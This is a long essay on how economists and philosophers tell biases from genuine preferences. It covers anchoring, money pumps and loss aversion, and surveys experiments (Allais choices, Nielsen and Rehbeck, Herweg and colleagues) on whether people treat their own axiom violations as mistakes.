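Armstrong infers that people share normative assumptions from how often their verdicts agree. *Three anchorings* describes a standard test of anchoring. Experimenters ask people to think of the last two digits of their social security number, then ask whether they would pay that amount for some chocolates, and finally what they would actually pay. The digits influence the price people give, and almost everyone calls this a bias. People will also pay more for delicious chocolates than for disgusting ones, and hardly anyone would call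 that a bias, even though in both cases changing one detail changes the price.

In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong keeps the behaviour constant and varies the setting. In the first version, a shopper will pay $45 for a bottle of wine after hearing the number 90 but only $25 after hearing 10. In the second, nobody mentions a number, and the shopper offers $45 if the seller has just complimented them and $25 if the seller has insulted them. The third is the same as the second, except that the shopper knows the whole exchange, including the price, will be broadcast to the world. Armstrong classes the response to the number as a bias and the response to the broadcast insult as perfectly rational. The response to the private insult falls somewhere in between.

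The price moves by $20 each time, so the shopper's behaviour can't explain the different verdicts. Armstrong explains them by the stories we tell about ourselves and others, in which a few complex concerns, such as shame, joy or honour, account for most of what people do. An insult involves one of these concerns, and an audience adds the fear of looking weak. A random number in a quiet classroom involves none of them, so we assume that no real preference is at stake and that any effect on the price is an error. When we find a small, isolated preference, we tend to call it a quirk or a compulsion, something the person could lose without becoming someone else.

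Armstrong concludes that rationality is "mainly a theory about what doesn't matter". Logic alone rules out very little. A person who prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch is not inconsistent, because we accept that the time of day affects what people want to eat. If their preference depended on the colour of the waiter's tie, we would think them confused, but only because we assume ties are irrelevant to food.

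Economists face the same difficulty when they decide which options to treat as identical. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a cafeteria customer who takes the cake or the fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. These choices look contradictory to an observer who counts only two options, cake and fruit, but not to one who treats "cake at the front" and "cake at the back" as different options.

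Economists often try to show that a set of preferences is irrational by describing a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the person where they started but poorer. For example, in *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) imagines someone who compares flats in pairs and prefers whichever has more advantages.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
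| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

D beats C on size and commute, E beats D on size and nature, and C beats E on commute and nature. An estate agent who charges €10 per switch can therefore collect €30 by moving this person from C to D to E and back to C, and can then repeat the cycle.

A commenter under Armstrong's post pointed out that the person might enjoy making the choices. They would then be paying €30 a round for a pastime, just as someone who loved being anchored might pay to hear more random numbers. An observer who didn't know that people enjoy coffee might think a café was pumping its regulars for money, since they pay every morning and have nothing to show for it by evening. A money pump reveals an error only if we already know that the person doesn't care about the trading itself, and we can't learn that from the trades.

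### The clickbait filter

Armstrong's practical example is a company such as Facebook that wants to show its users less clickbait, roughly material that people are likely to click on but don't really want to see. The programmers collect some examples and train a neural network to find other posts that people engage with in the same way. They then label the network's suggestions as right or wrong, retrain it, and repeat until they are satisfied.

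This may work well. But programmers, like machines, cannot infer preferences from behaviour alone, so clicks are not enough to tell them what users do not want to see. They rely on their own assumptions about what users want when they choose the first examples, label the suggestions and decide that the filter is good enough.

Programmers who train a network to recognise objects also rely on their own judgement, but they have a fairly objective standard to meet. If a network has learned to recognise dumbbells partly by the arms that hold them, removing the arms from its concept of a dumbbell corrects a mistake. Programmers who stop a clickbait filter from hiding celebrity gossip may think they are correcting the same kind of mistake, but they are deciding that people who read gossip want to read it.

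Armstrong thinks the programmers may go ahead anyway, because they share most of their assumptions with their users and have no other easy method. But they should remember that they are making assumptions, for two reasons. The first is that evolution left humans with a collection of makeshift ideas about preferences, which don't form one natural category. A filter based on these ideas will probably go wrong in new situations and need further assumptions to repair it. For instance, a filter trained on headlines may not help much with videos that play automatically, since nobody has to click on them.

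The other reason is that programmers and users sometimes disagree. An engineer who finds horoscopes embarrassing may label them clickbait, although some users look forward to theirs every morning. Programmers are more likely to watch for these cases if they know the filter reflects their own opinions.

### Clear cases and borderline cases

If "bias" is a vague word, we should expect people to agree about anchoring and disagree about loss aversion. Vague words have both clear and borderline cases, and a small enough change never seems to move anything across the border. Thoma's example is "tasteful". Some flats are clearly tacky, and replacing one ornate golden door handle cannot make a tacky flat tasteful, but replacing all the fixtures can.

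Supervaluation is a philosophical method for reasoning with vague words. We consider every acceptable way of drawing a sharp line, and count a claim as true if it holds on all of them, false if it fails on all of them, and neither if it holds on only some. Suppose we could reasonably start calling men tall anywhere between 5 feet 10 inches and 6 feet 2 inches. A man of 6 feet 6 inches is then definitely tall, and a man of 6 feet is a borderline case. The earlier test for drives, which asked whether all the admissible planner-reward pairs give the same answer, works the same way.

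Under supervaluation, we can say that anchoring is definitely a bias without finding the one correct line between values and biases, as long as every acceptable line puts anchoring on the bias side. But our shared assumptions determine which lines are acceptable, and supervaluation gives us no independent reason to accept those assumptions.

Knowing that anchoring is a bias may also be less useful than it sounds. We can tell that the numbers distorted both of the shopper's offers, but not what the shopper would have offered without them. Armstrong's model gives an answer of $30 only because it specifies how strongly the number affects the price, which a real helper would not know.

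For loss aversion, the method separates disputed bets from clear ones. Let a be the weight that losses really have for the gambler, and suppose that any value of a from 1 to 2 is acceptable. A coin toss that wins G dollars or loses $100 is then worth ½G − 50a.

| Possible win | What the bet is worth to the gambler | What the gambler does | Is that right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | −60 to −10 | Refuses | Yes, for every acceptable a |
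| $150 | −25 to +25 | Refuses | Depends on a |
| $300 | +50 to +100 | Accepts | Yes, for every acceptable a |

The gambler's choices are open to question only when the possible win is between $100 and $200.

A helper still has to be consistent within the acceptable range. An adviser who counts the client's losses once when selling shares and twice when selling insurance judges badly, even if each figure is acceptable by itself, because no single value of *a* supports both pieces of advice.

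The range is also open to dispute. Supervaluation cannot show that someone who accepts only a = 1 is mistaken, and requiring consistency does not narrow the range either. Thoma is willing to grant that rational people should have precise and consistent preferences, but points out that a person may have several ways to become consistent and no existing desire that favours one of them. Until the person settles on one, their welfare may be indeterminate within some range. Thoma calls it a fallacy to measure people's welfare precisely just because they ought to have precise preferences.

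This fallacy can lead a helper to correct people who are not making a mistake. For example, someone might waver between a small, tasteful flat with a short commute and a large, tacky one near the countryside, without being worse off for it. An economist who assumes they truly prefer one flat will treat every choice of the other as an error, and may try to prevent it.

### Economists without true preferences

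Many behavioural economists assume that people have consistent true preferences but that psychological errors keep them from acting on them. They try to work out what people would have chosen without those errors, a method called preference purification. Infante and colleagues argue that this treats a person as an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a psychological shell. Although psychology explains the shell, nobody explains how the agent inside comes to have consistent preferences.

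An experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler illustrates the difficulty. Students who had to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Others, who received the mug first and could then sell it, typically wanted $7.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes hardly seems a good reason to value it at more than twice as much. But even if we agree that the difference is irrational, we do not know whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

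A believer in true preferences might say that the right value is the one the students would give with full information, perfect self-control and unlimited reasoning ability. Infante and colleagues respond by imagining Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit by taking whichever is at the front of the cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his mental limits. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more enjoyable the cake would be. If those facts do not determine which is better overall, greater intelligence will not produce an answer. SuperReasoner still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front, and does not seem to break any rule of good reasoning by following it.

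The example shows that perfect reasoning would not necessarily supply a right answer about the cake, so anyone who thinks Joe has a true preference needs another reason to believe it. The example does not prove that there is no right answer, because Infante and colleagues assume that the facts leave the matter open.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes. Energy companies often sell the same electricity at different prices, and customers confused by complicated tariffs fail to choose the cheapest. Economists can safely call this a mistake because almost everyone would rather pay less for the same thing, but there is no similar ranking of cake and fruit.

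Governments still have to make decisions on behalf of people whose choices are inconsistent. Officials in a public health service, for example, may use surveys to find out how much patients value different treatments, and the answers often depend on the wording of the questions. In 2001, Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a way to correct such answers. Sugden (2022) argues in *Debiasing or regularisation?* that we should see their method as "regularising" people's preferences, which means adjusting them to fit a standard the official chooses, without claiming to uncover what people truly want.

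The official first fits a model to a person's choices. In this model, u(x) is the value of an outcome x, and r is the reference point from which the person measures gains and losses. Outcomes at or above r count as u(x), while outcomes below r count as

u(r) − λ[u(r) − u(x)],

where λ is the extra weight on losses. The official then keeps u but sets λ to 1. For the gambler, if we measure value in dollars and set r at zero, λ starts at 2. Changing it to 1 raises the value of the $150 bet from −25 to +25.

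An economist who regards loss aversion as a bias would also arrive at +25, but would say that the gambler really wants the bet and is wrong to refuse it. Sugden's official says only that public decisions should give equal weight to gains and losses, and that +25 is the best estimate of the gambler's welfare under that rule. Officials who overrule people's private choices on this basis have to be open about what they are doing, and can't claim to be helping people to get what they already wanted. (Sugden presents this as a defensible reading of the 2001 method, but would prefer to judge policies by the opportunities they give people.)

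The official also has to choose how to regularise. Sugden mentions that one could skip the model with λ and fit a consistent theory of choice directly to what the person does. For example, gaining x dollars might be worth 1 − e^(−0.004x) to the gambler, with losses as negative values of x. The $150 bet is then worth about −0.02 and the $300 bet about +0.10, so this formula fits both decisions and implies that refusing the $150 bet was right. Two officials could therefore start from the same choices and require the same kind of consistency, yet disagree about whether refusing that bet was right.

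But the formula also implies, absurdly, that the gambler should refuse an even chance of losing $200 or winning any sum, however large. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that theories of this type generally imply implausible caution about large bets if we fit them to people's caution about small ones. This is a good reason to distrust the formula, but it also shows that the official must decide which features of the gambler's choices to preserve.

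Bernheim, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), also regards true preferences as fictions. He suggests that people have many separate feelings and concerns, which they combine only when they have to choose or answer a question, and may weigh differently each time. He still thinks economists can identify mistakes.

In Bernheim's example, Norma can take a red box containing apples or a yellow box containing pears. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears, and takes the yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas. Her choice is a mistake because she would have taken the apples if she had looked inside both boxes. Someone who said Norma was wrong to prefer apples to pears would only be disagreeing with her about what is good. Bernheim therefore accepts people's judgements about what they want for its own sake, and overrules their judgements about how to get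 it only when they have misunderstood the options. If Norma understands her options and is still inconsistent, Bernheim leaves the matter partly unresolved.

Sugden objects that we often cannot tell how people understood their options. When offered lotteries, many people choose as if a 1% chance of winning nothing were much larger than 1%. But the experimenters have just told them the probability, and Infante and colleagues suggest that people would repeat it correctly if asked, so they apparently have not misunderstood it. Bernheim replies that economists can look for misunderstandings directly, by studying memory, attention and learning.

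That reply works for Norma, since we can ask her what she thinks is in the box. It is less helpful for the gambler, who fully understands the bet and may be wrong, at most, about how losing would feel. Anchoring is also a difficult case for Bernheim's definition. If the number 90 leads shoppers to think the wine is better than it is, they have misunderstood something. But if it raises their offer even though they know everything about the wine, the definition does not clearly count the offer as a mistake, although nearly everyone would. Our confidence that anchoring is a bias seems to depend on an assumption about what people care about, as well as on evidence of misunderstanding.

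Economists and philosophers still disagree about how much of preference purification survives these objections. Sugden (2021), in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, maintains that most work on what behavioural economists should recommend still relies on an inner rational agent. Thoma (2021), in *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics*, argues that the framework Bernheim developed with Antonio Rangel withstands Sugden's criticism. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends the idea behind purification by treating rationality as a requirement that a person's attitudes fit together, rather than as an agent inside the person. This makes purification more psychologically plausible, but attitudes can fit together in more than one way, so an economist still needs another reason to choose one of those ways.

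### Whose agreement counts

People may not need to settle these questions before they act. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Cass Sunstein, a leading advocate of using behavioural research in policy, hopes for an "incompletely theorized agreement", a principle people can accept while disagreeing about fundamentals. For example, Infante and colleagues and the economists they criticise can all agree that paying more for the same electricity is a mistake.

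People might agree because they share the same error. Those who hate losing money will probably sympathise with the gambler, so if most people found the refusal reasonable, their judgement might reflect their own dislike of losing more than the merits of the bet. But people do not always excuse the drives they share. Most of us are susceptible to anchoring, and we still call it a bias.

People can also agree because they are all wrong about the facts. In *Anchoring vs Taste*, Armstrong describes a non-human agent that behaves exactly like a person buying chocolates but works differently inside. Armstrong judges this agent's anchoring to be a preference and its response to whether the chocolates contain nuts to be a bias. If we discovered that human minds worked like this, we should presumably change our verdict on anchoring, however many people had agreed with it.

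A realist could say that the verdict was always about a fact, and Armstrong could reply, as with the wiring diagrams, that the fact doesn't settle the question without a normative assumption. In practice, both would want to know how the mind works before trusting the general opinion.

Another worry is that people agree only because they share a culture. Armstrong concedes in *Normative assumptions* that different cultures would resolve the inconsistencies in human values "very differently". However, there is little evidence either way on whether people from different cultures would agree about which drives are biases. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, which suggests that culture affects how people interpret one another but does not show that they would disagree about whether a particular drive is a bias. As evidence of agreement,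 Armstrong reports never having heard anyone defend anchoring as a preference, and predicts how people would react to the rude chocolate seller without running the experiment.

Armstrong replies to the worry about culture that humans are nearly identical compared with agents that make assumptions at random. This is true, and it may explain why people can understand strangers at all. But two people can be that similar and still disagree about the seller who insults his customers. Where honour is very important, offering him less may be good sense even if nobody else will ever know, but it may seem like a lapse where people pride themselves on keeping their feelings out of business. Neither group, though, has any obvious reason to defend being influenced by a random number.

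If so, anchoring would still be a clear bias after consulting a wider range of people, but there would be more borderline cases. Consulting more people would also not tell a helper what to do for a shopper who has just walked away from a good bottle of wine because the seller was rude. The helper would do better to find out what the rudeness meant to that shopper than to ask how most people would have taken it.

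## Do people disown their inconsistent choices when they see them?

If a person's own considered view separates values from biases, experimenters should be able to observe that view by showing people that their choices conflict with a principle they accept. People might then change the choices, which suggests a mistake, or give up the principle, which suggests that they meant what they chose. If their view is settled, they should also reach the same answer when the conflict is presented differently. Economists and psychologists have run this kind of test since the 1960s, mostly with lotteries.

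### The Allais choices

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave people two choices. The first was between $10 for sure and an 80% chance of $13.50. The second was between a 25% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $13.50. Many people take the sure $10 in the first and the chance of $13.50 in the second.

The second choice is the first with every chance divided by four. It is like picking one of four envelopes at random when three are empty and one contains the first choice. If you would take the sure $10 after opening the right envelope, it seems your plan before picking should be to take it, which gives you a 25% chance of $10. The independence axiom generalizes this reasoning. If you prefer lottery A to lottery B, you should also prefer a mixture of A and any third lottery C to a mixture of B and C in the same proportions.

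Caution about money cannot explain the pattern. Write u(x) for how much winning x dollars is worth to the person, with u(0) = 0. Taking the sure $10 implies

u(10) > 0.8 × u(13.50),

and dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × u(10) > 0.2 × u(13.50).

So the person should also prefer the 25% chance of $10, whatever the shape of u.

At a 1952 conference in Paris, the French economist Maurice Allais put a related pair of choices to the statistician Leonard Savage. Here is a version with small prizes, in which you draw one of a hundred tickets.

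| | Tickets 1–20 | Tickets 21–25 | Tickets 26–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| First choice, risky | $13.50 | $0 | $10 |
| Second choice, safe | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| Second choice, risky | $13.50 | $0 | $0 |

Under Savage's theory, tickets 26 to 100 should not affect either decision, because they pay the same whichever lottery you pick. Economists call this the sure-thing principle, and it follows from independence. If you cover the last column, the two choices are identical. But Savage had picked the safe lottery in the first choice and the risky one in the second. On reflection he changed the second answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais saw no error, because picking the risky lottery in the first choice means giving up a certain prize, while in the second you will probably win nothing either way.

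### Arguing with people about their choices

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. They gave 29 people a pair of Allais choices, showed each person an argument against their choices, and asked them to choose again. Breaking the principle remained the most common response. However, the group was small and no money was at stake.

Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test in 2024 with 147 people and real payments. At first, 60 people broke the sure-thing principle, and 32 of them followed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who followed it at first, 33 broke it after reading Allais's argument. The number breaking the principle therefore went from 60 to 61.

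The arguments did change how people violated the independence axiom. Before reading them, people showed Allais's pattern about as often as its reverse, which is choosing the risky lottery first and the safe one second. Afterwards, 50 people showed Allais's pattern and only 11 showed the reverse. Nobody had offered them an argument for the reverse pattern, and it is hard to think of one. Most of those who gave it up probably thought they had made a mistake.

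Altogether, 65 of the 147 changed sides after reading a single argument. They were probably not just obeying the experimenter, because Savage's argument persuaded a larger share of its readers than Allais's did. In a separate experiment, Kruse found that people were about as likely to switch after reading both arguments as after reading one.

Armstrong's press-freedom poll lacked evidence for the claim that some questions about values have no right answer, and this result comes close to supplying it. But the experimenters did not show the converts the argument for changing back, so we don't know how firm their new views were. Of the other 82 people, 54 followed the principle throughout and 28 broke it throughout. So the Allais choices may have a settled answer for some people and not for others.

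### Picking a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people about the principles first. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, and three stages.

In the first stage, participants saw eighteen rules, drawn with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries with prizes from $0 to $30. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a later choice for them or make that choice themselves. Six rules were standard axioms, and six were the same axioms reversed, to catch people who would agree to anything. Under the reverse of transitivity, for example, someone who picks A over B and B over C should pick C over A. The last six were meaningless distractors.

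In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between lotteries picked to tempt them into breaking the axioms. In the third, they saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. The experimenters paid each person for one decision, drawn at random from the original and revised ones, so letting a rule they disliked make a choice for them could cost participants money.

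The table gives the results in per cent. The last three columns cover only people who had selected an axiom and then broken it.

| Axiom | What it requires | Selected it | Selected its reverse | Changed lotteries | Dropped axiom | Left conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 83 | 12 | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Dominance | Pick A if it gives at least as good a chance as B of beating any amount | 90 | 9 | 29 | 21 | 49 |
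| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 83 | 11 | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Independence | If you pick A over B, pick A mixed with C over B mixed with C | 83 | 14 | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Branch independence | If you pick A mixed with C over B mixed with C, do the same when D replaces C | 82 | 15 | 55 | 0 | 41 |
| Consistency | If you pick A over B once, always do so | 85 | 5 | 79 | 0 | 13 |

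Across all 468 conflicts, people changed their lottery choices in 47%, dropped the axiom in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. In the remaining few, they did both or made changes that still broke the axiom. With the reversed axioms, they changed their lottery choices in 20% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 35%. Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that people often see their violations as mistakes, but were careful not to say that every violation is one.

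The conflicts that people left alone are harder to interpret. In one of the dominance questions, lottery A paid $9.75 with a probability of 85%, $9 with 5% and $1.25 with 10%. Lottery B paid $9.75 with 90%, $1.50 with 5% and $1.25 with 5%. B is at least as likely as A to pay more than any given amount, and for some amounts it is more likely. Nielsen and Rehbeck report that 59 people who had selected the dominance rule still picked A, and that 27 of them left the conflict alone. Few of them can have preferred the worse lottery after thinking it through. More likely they did not see the problem or did not want to spend more time on it. In a version of the experiment that charged people $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity and 65% at the last, which looks like fatigue.

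The results are also weak for independence, the axiom Allais and Savage disagreed about. One test paired a choice between $10 for sure and an 80% chance of $13.50 with a second version that divided both chances of winning by the same number. In this test, 37 people broke the independence axiom after selecting it. Of these, 21 left the conflict unresolved, 11 changed their lotteries and 4 dropped the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck then tested independence online with 500 people, who changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts and to fit its reverse in 31% too. People who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning did not favor the axiom more. They dropped it about as often as they changed their choices, while lower scorers were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the axiom.

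Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data axiom by axiom. The original analysis had treated several conflicts from one person as if they came from different people, and had given more weight to axioms with more test questions. After correcting for this, they found that people revised towards the real axiom significantly more often than towards its reverse for only two axioms, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. Violations of the other four may still be mistakes. For consistency, only seven conflicts involved the reversed rule, which left very little data for comparison.

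They also ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. The effect appeared again but was smaller. On average, people corrected 21% of their violations of the axiom and 7% of their violations of its reverse. However, 51% had initially selected the reversed rule, compared with 12% in the laboratory, which raises doubts about how many understood the pictures.

Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for why people keep violating the independence axiom. People may reject the axiom, or mixtures of lotteries may be too complicated for them to notice that they have broken it. A helper should do opposite things depending on which explanation is right, and the data do not show which one is.

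### Who gets counted

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) modified the same experiment and reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. They suspected that the absurd reversed rules had made the real axioms look good by comparison, so they left the reversed rules out. They also called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules, and let people reconsider all their choices about an axiom together, whether or not there was a conflict.

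They also displayed the lotteries so that people could see what they would have won by choosing differently. In one example, both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. The first dominates the second. But on one fifth of draws, the first pays nothing when the second would have paid €30. Someone who dreads the regret of missing that €30 might sensibly take the second.

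Fewer people selected the axioms this time. Of the 237 participants in the main analysis, 83% selected dominance, 68% transitivity, 54% consistency and only 40% branch independence. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up selecting the axiom and obeying it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. About 70% of the clear cases were intentional.

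Herweg and colleagues' results differ from Nielsen and Rehbeck's largely because the two studies included different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied revisions only by people who had selected the axiom, while Herweg and colleagues included everyone. When Herweg and colleagues excluded those who had not initially selected it, the share of intentional violations fell sharply.

| Axiom | Intentional, everyone included | Intentional, only those who first selected the axiom |
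|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

Both ways of counting can skew the result. Leaving out people who never wanted the axiom removes those most likely to have broken it on purpose. But including them means counting a violation as intentional when someone turned down the assistant, chose as they liked and then changed nothing. That person may have rejected the axiom, or may prefer to make their own decisions. People who selected an axiom, saw what it ruled out and then dropped it provide better evidence of intention. In 29% of the intentional cases, people changed their minds about the axiom.

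How the lotteries were displayed mattered less than Herweg and colleagues expected. Another 112 people saw them in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, which hides the chance of regret. Most of the clear violations of transitivity, consistency and branch independence were still intentional. Nobody broke dominance, because the plainer format made the better lottery easy to spot. A conference abstract, *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes*, also reports weaker support for the axioms than Nielsen and Rehbeck found. It appears to describe an early stage of the same project, so it should not count as separate evidence.

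### Reconsidering without a rule

People can also notice a conflict without anyone stating a principle. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), 596 Cornell University students made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Some choices offered the same chances of the same incomes in different forms, such as a two-step gamble and a single gamble. The experimenters then put two of a student's answers side by side and asked whether it made sense to choose the same in both or differently.

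Among the 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later, inconsistencies between such pairs fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible. Circular choices, like those of the person comparing three flats, fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Students revised 46% of the time when their answers conflicted, but only 1.9% of the time when the experimenters queried answers that already agreed, so they were not changing their answers just because someone had asked. As Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge, students may still have taken the question as a hint that consistency was the right response.

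Students broke one principle as often after repeated reconsideration as before. Under this principle, what might have happened but didn't should not affect a choice. But regret depends on what might have been, as does disappointment at getting less money than one could have had. People may care about what might have been and not regard this as an error.

The students were also about as cautious, on average, after reconsidering as before, although the estimates are rough. Their answers did not all become bolder or all become safer, so a helper who saw only the original answers could not have known which ones to correct. The same was true of the two prices for the coffee mug.

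### Is there a better test for mistakes?

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of error that do not depend on people accepting an axiom. They call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information as the person, full knowledge of the person's aims and a perfect ability to pursue them would choose differently. They compared three tests in experiments with more than 4,000 people.

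One of their questions offered $25 for sure or an 80% chance of $30, and a companion question divided both chances by five. People took the safer option 15 percentage points more often, on average, in questions of the undivided kind. This is the same pattern as with the $10 and $13.50, and the three tests disagree about it:

- The experimenters asked people to write down the chances and prizes before choosing. Those who got them right showed a gap of 15 points, and those who got them wrong a gap of 8, so misunderstanding does not seem to cause the pattern.
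- Low confidence in a choice might be a sign of error. By this test, the people who did *not* show the pattern were the ones making mistakes.
- People also did similar sums with no risk involved, where one answer was plainly better. The pattern appeared there too, which suggests faulty arithmetic. But it mostly disappeared among people who had realised that there was no risk.

Bernheim and colleagues conclude that the first test misses many real errors and the other two are unreliable. They also doubt that any evidence could show that people who understand every option and pursue their aims without error should have different aims. If Allais's defenders fit this description, no experiment will prove them wrong.

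### Revealing a standard or creating one

When Savage changed his answer, he may have discovered what he had wanted all along, or he may have talked himself into wanting something new. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden) examines his reasoning alongside behavioural economists' claims to find the preferences hidden behind people's inconsistent choices. Savage had broken a principle of his own theory, whereas most people in these experiments probably first saw the axioms during the experiment.

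Nielsen and Rehbeck reply that their participants chose the rules for themselves before seeing any of the lotteries, so when the conflict came up later, they were in effect taking their own advice. Participants also chose the axioms far more often than their reverses, which shows that most were not agreeing to everything.

Benjamin and colleagues, quoted by Herweg and colleagues, object that the method encourages people to accept an axiom without giving them any reason to refuse it. A row of coloured circles does not show that the independence axiom rules out paying extra for certainty. Someone may accept the axiom without knowing this, much as people sign contracts they haven't read closely, and it is not obvious that they should then be bound by it.

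One test is whether different methods lead people to the same standard. For transitivity, the results are fairly consistent. Many people repair circular choices both when they have selected the rule and when nobody has mentioned one. The results for independence are much less consistent. In the laboratory, people who had picked the rule from a picture were more likely to change their lottery choices than to drop the rule. But when people read arguments about particular lotteries, as many abandoned the principle as adopted it.

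Someone who favors considered views could accept that reflection sometimes creates a standard, since they care about where a person ends up. But if people adopt one standard after seeing a picture and another after being given an argument, whoever designs the experiment helps choose the answer.

### What the evidence supports for each axiom

| Principle | Verdict on violations | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
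| Transitivity | Probably mistakes | People repair them with or without a stated rule, though Herweg and colleagues found many who did not want to |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Probably mistakes, for those who notice | The only result here that a new sample has confirmed against the reversed rule, but most people in that sample left their violations alone |
| Dominance | Usually mistakes | Violations vanished in one experiment when the better lottery was easy to see; regret may explain some of the rest |
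| Same gamble in one step or two | Probably mistakes | Students brought their answers into line without seeing a rule |
| Consistency | Neither | People often choose differently between lotteries they like about equally, so either answer may suit them |
| Independence, in Allais's pattern | Neither | Arguments move people in both directions, and some hold firm on each side |
| Independence, in the reverse pattern | Probably mistakes | Many people gave it up, and it has no obvious defence |
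| Branch independence | Neither, leaning towards preference | Most people in Bonn, where Herweg and colleagues worked, did not want the axiom, but Nielsen and Rehbeck had only 22 conflicts to study |
| Ignoring what might have been | Leaning towards preference | Repeated reconsideration had no effect, though only one study tested it, with imaginary money |

These verdicts are about groups, but a helper usually has one person to deal with. In Humphrey and Kruse's experiment, 17 people made the Allais choices both before and after reading Savage's argument. The fact that most violations of some other axiom are mistakes would be a poor reason to overrule one of those people. The verdicts also don't carry over easily to the gambler who turns down a chance to win $150 or lose $100. The worst outcome in the lotteries that people played for money in these experiments was winning nothing, so nobody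 had to decide how much a loss should count.

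## When the verdict changes what should be done: loss aversion and retirement

A government that sets an official retirement age has to account for loss aversion before anyone has settled whether it is a value or a bias. Many workers treat the official age as the normal time to stop and see any work after it as a loss of free time. Some pension reforms are worth making whether loss aversion is a value or a bias, while others would do good in one case and harm in the other.

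### Why the status of loss aversion is disputed

Many studies have found that people act as if losses count more than equal gains. *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence* (Reck and Seibold, 2023) cites field studies of taxi drivers' hours, job searches, tax returns and house sales, as well as laboratory experiments from around the world. In experiments with coffee mugs, owners say how much they would sell a mug for, buyers say how much they would pay, and a third group says what sum would be as good as getting a mug. The owners' price is further above that sum than the buyers' price is below it. Since owners give up a mug and buyers give up money, people seem to be more averse to losing goods than to losing money.

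It is less clear why people act this way. In 2006, Kermer and colleagues traced loss aversion to a forecasting error, in which people expect losses to hurt more than they do. Most people would call that a bias. Reck and Seibold think later studies by Sokol-Hessner and others support the opposite view. These studies suggest that the pain is real, link it to activity in the amygdala, and find that people become less loss averse when they use techniques for managing their emotions. But a real pain can still be a poor reason for a decision. It is also unclear whether the techniques help people judge more clearly or numb them to something they care about.

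Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether people look loss averse because they struggle with complicated options. Participants valued lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors" of them, such as 10% of $25 for certain. A mirror of the 150/100 gamble would pay half of $150 minus half of $100, which is $25 with no chance of a loss. People misjudged the mirrors in much the same ways as the lotteries, and often by as much. They appeared loss averse even when no loss was possible. Those who made these errors with mirrors tended to make them with lotteries too. Oprea concluded that much of what economists had taken for attitudes to risk comes from mistakes about complex options.

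Banki and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed the data and attributed the result to confusion about the experiment. They found that the match between lotteries and mirrors came from the 75% of participants who had made errors on comprehension questions. These participants also chose plainly worse options five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies. Oprea replied that the comment exaggerates the confusion, and that the remaining participants' answers tend in the same direction when all of them are considered instead of the median.

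The newest criticism comes from Bernheim and colleagues, whose own test with riskless sums raised the same worry about confusion. They list six possible explanations for a match between risky and riskless choices, and only three imply that the risky choices are mistakes. But they studied caution about small bets and the Allais pattern, not loss aversion.

Oprea's results give us good reason to suspect faulty arithmetic when someone turns down a complicated gamble. They are less informative about a worker who retires at 65, because that worker has no probabilities to combine. Repeating the classic experiments may not help much either. Nilsson and Juslin argue in *Replications will not help* that we can learn little about people's attitudes to risk from the problems Kahneman and Tversky used in 1979.

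### Going without a verdict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed a way to judge welfare without deciding what people truly want. Under their rule, option x is better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any admissible frame. A frame is a feature of the situation, such as a number the person has just heard, that may affect the choice but that an adviser treats as irrelevant to how good the options are.

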